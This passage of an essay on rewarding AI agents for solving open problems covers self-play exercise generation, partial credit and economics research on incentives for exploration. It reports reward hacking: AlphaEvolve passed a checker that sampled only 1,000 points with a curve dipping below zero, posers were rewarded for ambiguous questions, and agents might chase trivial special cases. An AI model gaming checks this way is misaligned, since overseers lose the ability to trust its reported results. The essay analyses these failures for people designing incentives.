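Another response is to practise on easier problems. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) had a single model both pose programming puzzles and solve them, and ran the code to check the answers. For each puzzle it posed, the model earned one minus the share of attempts that succeeded, or nothing if no attempt succeeded. Impossible and trivial puzzles therefore both earned zero. The model's results on coding and mathematics tests rivalled those of models trained on tens of thousands of human-written examples.

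If the model makes eight attempts at each puzzle, a puzzle with a success rate of p earns on average

(1 − p) − (1 − p)⁸.

The expected reward peaks at 0.65, when the model has about a 26% chance of solving the puzzle on each attempt. A puzzle with a 2% chance has an expected reward of only 0.13, because the model usually fails all eight times and the puzzle looks impossible. The reward therefore produces moderately hard exercises rather than attempts at the hardest problems.

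The poser can also make a problem look hard by making it unclear. *R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) rewarded the poser for problems on which about half of the solver's answers agreed. An ambiguous question that splits the answers evenly earns the full reward but teaches the solver nothing useful. *R-Zero* also had no independent answers, so it treated the solver's most common answer as correct. One small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, improved by about 6.5 points on mathematics tests, but the share of these most common answers that were actually correct fell from 79% to 63% over three rounds. *Absolute Zero* avoids wrong reference answers by running code, though its poser could still earn rewards for tedious puzzles.

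*Teaching Models to Teach Themselves* (Sundaram and colleagues, 2026) ties the reward to improvement on real problems. One copy of a model writes exercises, and a second copy trains on them. The first copy is rewarded only if the second gets better at a set of hard problems, each of which the original model had failed in all 128 attempts. This worked better than rewarding the first copy for the apparent difficulty of its exercises, and it avoided the loss of variety that such rewards often cause. The method needs hard problems with known answers, so for open problems a developer has to measure improvement on solved ones and hope that it carries over.

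### Partial credit

Success on some open problems comes in degrees. When mathematicians look for the densest arrangement of points, for example, any improvement on the record counts as progress, and an agent can learn even from attempts that fall short of the record.

*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) applied this to 67 problems using AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system. Language models write programs, a checker scores the programs' output, and the best programs become the starting point for new ones. AlphaEvolve matched the best known results on most of the problems and improved on several.

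Georgiev and colleagues also found that the system exploited weaknesses in the checkers. Suppose a curve has to stay above zero everywhere, but the checker tests it at only 1,000 points. A program can get a record score with a curve that dips below zero between those points. A stricter checker prevents this, but somebody first has to notice the problem. An unusually good score is a reason to look for such errors.

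In *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2026) combined partial credit with a reward for the best attempts. They kept training an open model on the one problem they wanted to solve, and weighted the rewards towards its most promising solutions because one excellent solution is more valuable than many decent ones. The method cost a few hundred dollars per problem and set new records on several, including Paul Erdős's question about overlapping sets of numbers. They reported results for every problem they attempted, so readers can see the method's success rate.

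Proofs are harder to score in this way, because a proof that is 90% complete may be worthless if the missing step is the hard part. Special cases are a safer basis for partial credit, since each is a theorem in its own right. But an agent paid a fixed amount for "progress" will look for the easiest special case that qualifies. If a full solution pays $50,000 with a 2% chance of success, and a trivial special case pays $5,000 with a 90% chance, the expected payment is $1,000 for attempting the full problem and $4,500 for attempting the special case. Before work begins, a sponsor should decide which special cases matter and what each is worth.

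### What studies of human researchers found

Economists have studied a related problem in human workers, who may avoid new ideas if early failures lower their pay or get them fired. *Motivating Innovation* (Manso, 2011) models a worker who can use a familiar method with a known success rate or try a new one that will probably do worse at first but might turn out to be better.

For example, suppose the familiar method succeeds half the time. The new one has a 35% chance of always working, and otherwise never works. A worker has two periods, and goes back to the familiar method if the new one fails in the first.

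| How the worker is paid | Expected pay if they start with the familiar method | If they try the new one |
|---|---|---|
| $100 for each success | $100 | $102.50 |
| $100 for each success, but fired after an early failure | $75 | $70 |
| $100 for a success in the second period only | $50 | $67.50 |

The new method is a bad choice under the threat of dismissal, but a much better choice than the alternative if the first period is ignored. Manso proves more generally that the best contract for encouraging exploration tolerates early failure and rewards later success. That contract may even pay more for early failure than for early success.

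Ederer and Manso (2013) tested this in *Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?*. People ran a simulated lemonade stand for 20 periods, choosing its location, recipe and price. They started with advice from a previous manager whose strategy was decent but not the best. Some were paid half of their profits from all 20 periods, some were paid half of their profits from only the last ten, and others got a fixed wage. By the end, about 80% of those paid only for the later periods had found the best location, compared with about 60% of those on a fixed wage and 40% of those paid for profits throughout. In a further test, the threat of early termination reduced exploration, and compensating people who were terminated partly restored it.

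*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compared biologists funded by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI) with similarly accomplished scientists who relied on standard grants from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). HHMI funds scientists for five years at a time, is lenient at the first review, and lets them change direction. NIH grants are usually shorter and pay for a project specified in advance. After their appointment, HHMI scientists published 39% more papers than the comparison group, and 96% more papers that ranked among the 1% most cited. They also published 35% more papers that were cited less than any of their own earlier work, as one would expect of people taking more risks.

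The study was not randomised. The researchers matched scientists on their earlier careers, but the institute may have seen promise that those records didn't show. It also gave its scientists more money, so the study can't separate the effect of tolerance from the effect of funding.

The lesson about timing probably transfers to AI agents, although an agent has no salary to lose. A developer who scores an agent's progress every hour, or stops runs that show no early progress, discourages unfamiliar approaches in much the same way. Scoring only the final result avoids this, but it gives the agent only one score for many hours of work, which makes it harder to learn what went right.

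Failure is useful in these studies because people remember it. The lemonade seller who tries a bad location knows not to go back. An agent that starts each attempt from scratch can make the same mistake 500 times, so tolerating its failures has little value unless it keeps notes or its developer trains it on what happened. Human attempts are also scarce, since a scientist can make only a few five-year attempts in a career. When an agent's attempt costs $200, a sponsor can often get more of them by paying for more computing.

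The institute could be tolerant because it had selected its scientists carefully and could decline to renew their funding, whereas STOC has to consider whatever people submit. Participants in the lemonade experiment couldn't claim profits they hadn't made, because the computer calculated profits for them. The experiment supports letting agents fail without penalty when they admit it, but gives no reason to be lenient about false claims.
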